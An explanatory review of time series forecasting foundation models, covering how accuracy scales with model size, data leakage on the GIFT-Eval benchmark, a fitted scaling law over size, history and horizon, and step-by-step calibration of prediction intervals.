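In 2026, the monitoring company Datadog released five sizes of one forecasting model, from 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) reports that each size forecast better than the one below it. All five used the same recipe, but the three larger models trained on 5.04 trillion values and the two smaller ones on 3.40 trillion, so some of the improvement between the two groups may come from the extra data.

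*Reverso* (2026) lists the scores of other families on GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark. The measure is mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a model's error by that of a simple reference forecast:

| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | MASE, smallest | MASE, largest | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xihe | 9.5 million to 1.5 billion | 0.766 | 0.711 | 7% |
| YingLong | 50 to 300 million | 0.822 | 0.798 | 3% |
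| Kairos | 10 to 50 million | 0.753 | 0.742 | 1% |
| Reverso | 0.2 to 2.6 million | 0.757 | 0.706 | 7% |

The sizes in between also improved in order. Khwaja and colleagues, who ranked models by CRPS, claim that Toto 2.0 is the only family to improve reliably with size, but the MASE figures don't support so strong a claim.

Model size was a poor predictor of accuracy across families. The largest Reverso model slightly outperformed the largest Xihe model, which has nearly 600 times as many parameters. TimesFM 2.5, with 200 million parameters, scored 0.705, while the older TimesFM 2.0, with 500 million, scored 0.758.

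Data leakage can affect scores as much as model size does. *Reverso* gives two scores for Chronos-2, a model with 120 million parameters: 0.720, and 0.698 for an entry marked as having data leakage. That gap of 0.022 is larger than Xihe's improvement of 0.018 from 94 million to 1.5 billion parameters. If larger models also memorize more of the public series they train on, leakage could make size look more useful than it is.

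Khwaja and colleagues reduced this risk by training Toto 2.0 only on Datadog's own measurements and artificial series. However, they chose the training recipe partly by its scores on GIFT-Eval's validation data, so those public series still influenced the design.

### Longer horizons

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, varied size, history and horizon together. They tested 21 models on 23 forecasting tasks and fitted this formula:

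ln R = 0.966 + 0.0429 ln H − 0.362 ln L − 0.00185 ln N ln L + 0.0222 (ln L)²

R is the model's error divided by the error of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last season's values. H is the number of steps forecast, L is the number of past values supplied, and N is the number of active parameters in millions.

The formula implies that increasing model size improves accuracy only slightly. Multiplying the number of parameters by ten lowers the relative error by 2.9% with 1,024 past values and by 3.8% with 8,192. Doubling the horizon raises the error by 3.0%, which cancels most or all of that gain. Going from 48 steps to 720 raises the error by 12%, and with 4,096 past values, a model would need about 1,900 times as many parameters to offset that increase.

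Larger models can also use slightly more history. According to the formula, extra past values stop helping after about 3,700 for a model with 4 million parameters and about 4,800 for one with 2.5 billion. Such a limit is plausible, since in one test in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), TimesFM's error fell from 36% with 180 past values to 21% with 1,260, then rose to 22.5% with 2,460.

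The formula has no term combining model size with horizon, so it gives larger models the same proportional advantage at every horizon. This is partly because Dai and colleagues preferred the simplest formula when others predicted only slightly better. To test the formula, they refitted it without the Toto 2.0 family and predicted that family's errors. Averaged over five horizons, the predictions were off by only 1.1% to 1.5% at the two history lengths they highlight. For individual combinations of size, history and horizon, the predictions were off by 11.5%, several times the benefit of a tenfold increase in size. A modest extra advantage for large models at long horizons could therefore have gone unnoticed.

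Khwaja and colleagues found that the larger Toto 2.0 models produced coherent forecasts well beyond the length they had trained on. The tests used artificial signals with patterns at several timescales, so the result may not carry over to real series.

The way a model produces a long forecast also matters. Toto 2.0 predicts all the future values in one pass, so it doesn't build on its own errors. It learned this by filling gaps of up to 512 steps, and its forecasts generally stayed stable to about 768 steps. For longer forecasts, it can predict one block at a time, treating its median forecast for each block as real data when it predicts the next.

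Foundation models can beat classical methods at long horizons, but they don't always. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* found that, on a dataset of network traffic, the error of Chronos-2 rose from 17% at 10 steps to 28% at 1,800, while the error of ARIMA, a standard statistical method, rose from 22% to over 65%. However, Khwaja and colleagues list closing the long-horizon gap with classical methods as one of the field's remaining problems.

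### Interval coverage at each step

Most forecasting models give a range, or interval, as well as a single value. An 80% interval should contain the outcome 80% of the time, and the share of outcomes it actually contains is its coverage. Intervals should normally widen as forecasts reach further ahead, because the future becomes harder to predict even for a perfect model.

A model that builds on its own median forecasts can fail to widen its intervals enough as it predicts further ahead. In a random walk where each step adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, the forecast for step 64 should have a standard deviation of 8. If a model forecasts in blocks of 16 steps and starts each block from the previous block's final median, with no uncertainty about that value, its predicted standard deviation never exceeds 4. Its 80% interval at step 64 will contain the outcome only 48% of the time.

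In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) found this kind of overconfidence in real models. They tested five foundation models on six datasets. They measured calibration error as the average gap between a predicted level, such as 90%, and the share of outcomes that fell below the value predicted for that level. The error grew as the models predicted further ahead, but on three datasets it was still near or below 5 percentage points at 64 steps.

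On longer forecasts, every model that fed its own predictions back in was overconfident, and predicting in shorter blocks made this worse. Following many randomly sampled futures reduced the error, because each future carried its uncertainty forward. The two models that could produce long forecasts without feeding predictions back tended to be better calibrated. The models differed in design, so the experiment doesn't show an effect of size.

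*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) does compare sizes, on 55 short-term forecasting tasks. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points:

| Model | All steps pooled | Average step | Worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai Small | 5.30 | 8.55 | 16.07 |
| Moirai Base | 5.36 | 8.29 | 15.79 |
| Moirai Large | 4.84 | 7.76 | 15.81 |
| Chronos-T5 Small | 10.35 | 12.53 | 19.60 |
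| Chronos-T5 Base | 10.24 | 12.40 | 19.39 |
| Chronos-Bolt Small | 5.23 | 8.33 | 15.69 |
| Chronos-Bolt Base | 5.05 | 8.04 | 14.94 |

Within each family, the largest model had the lowest average error, but the gain was at most 0.8 points. Chronos-T5 Small and Chronos-Bolt Small differed by 4.2 points. Chronos-T5 generates values one at a time from its own samples, while Chronos-Bolt predicts the levels directly, although other differences between them may also contribute to this gap.

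Pooling the steps hides errors that cancel out. If an 80% interval covers 90% of outcomes at early steps and 70% at late ones, its pooled coverage can be exactly 80%. Chance errors also make the average step look worse than the pooled figure, since each step has fewer outcomes. But chance alone doesn't explain the gap, which was statistically significant in 86% of the model and dataset combinations that had enough forecasts to test. The gap widened with longer horizons.

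The same caution applies to *$t_0$* (2026), which reports that a new forecasting model's pooled coverage was within 1.4 percentage points of the target at all eleven levels. A forecast can also have good coverage or a low ECE without being informative.

Recalibration can correct a general bias without retraining by relabeling a model's levels. For example, it uses the model's 95% level as the 90% level if that fits past outcomes better. On daily traffic data from Seattle, recalibration raised the coverage of Chronos-2's 90% intervals from 77% to 91%. Across all the models, the most common method cut the pooled error by 37% but the average error per step by only 19%. As with temperature scaling on clear and blurred pictures, one correction can't suit both early and late steps, so each part of the horizon needs its own.
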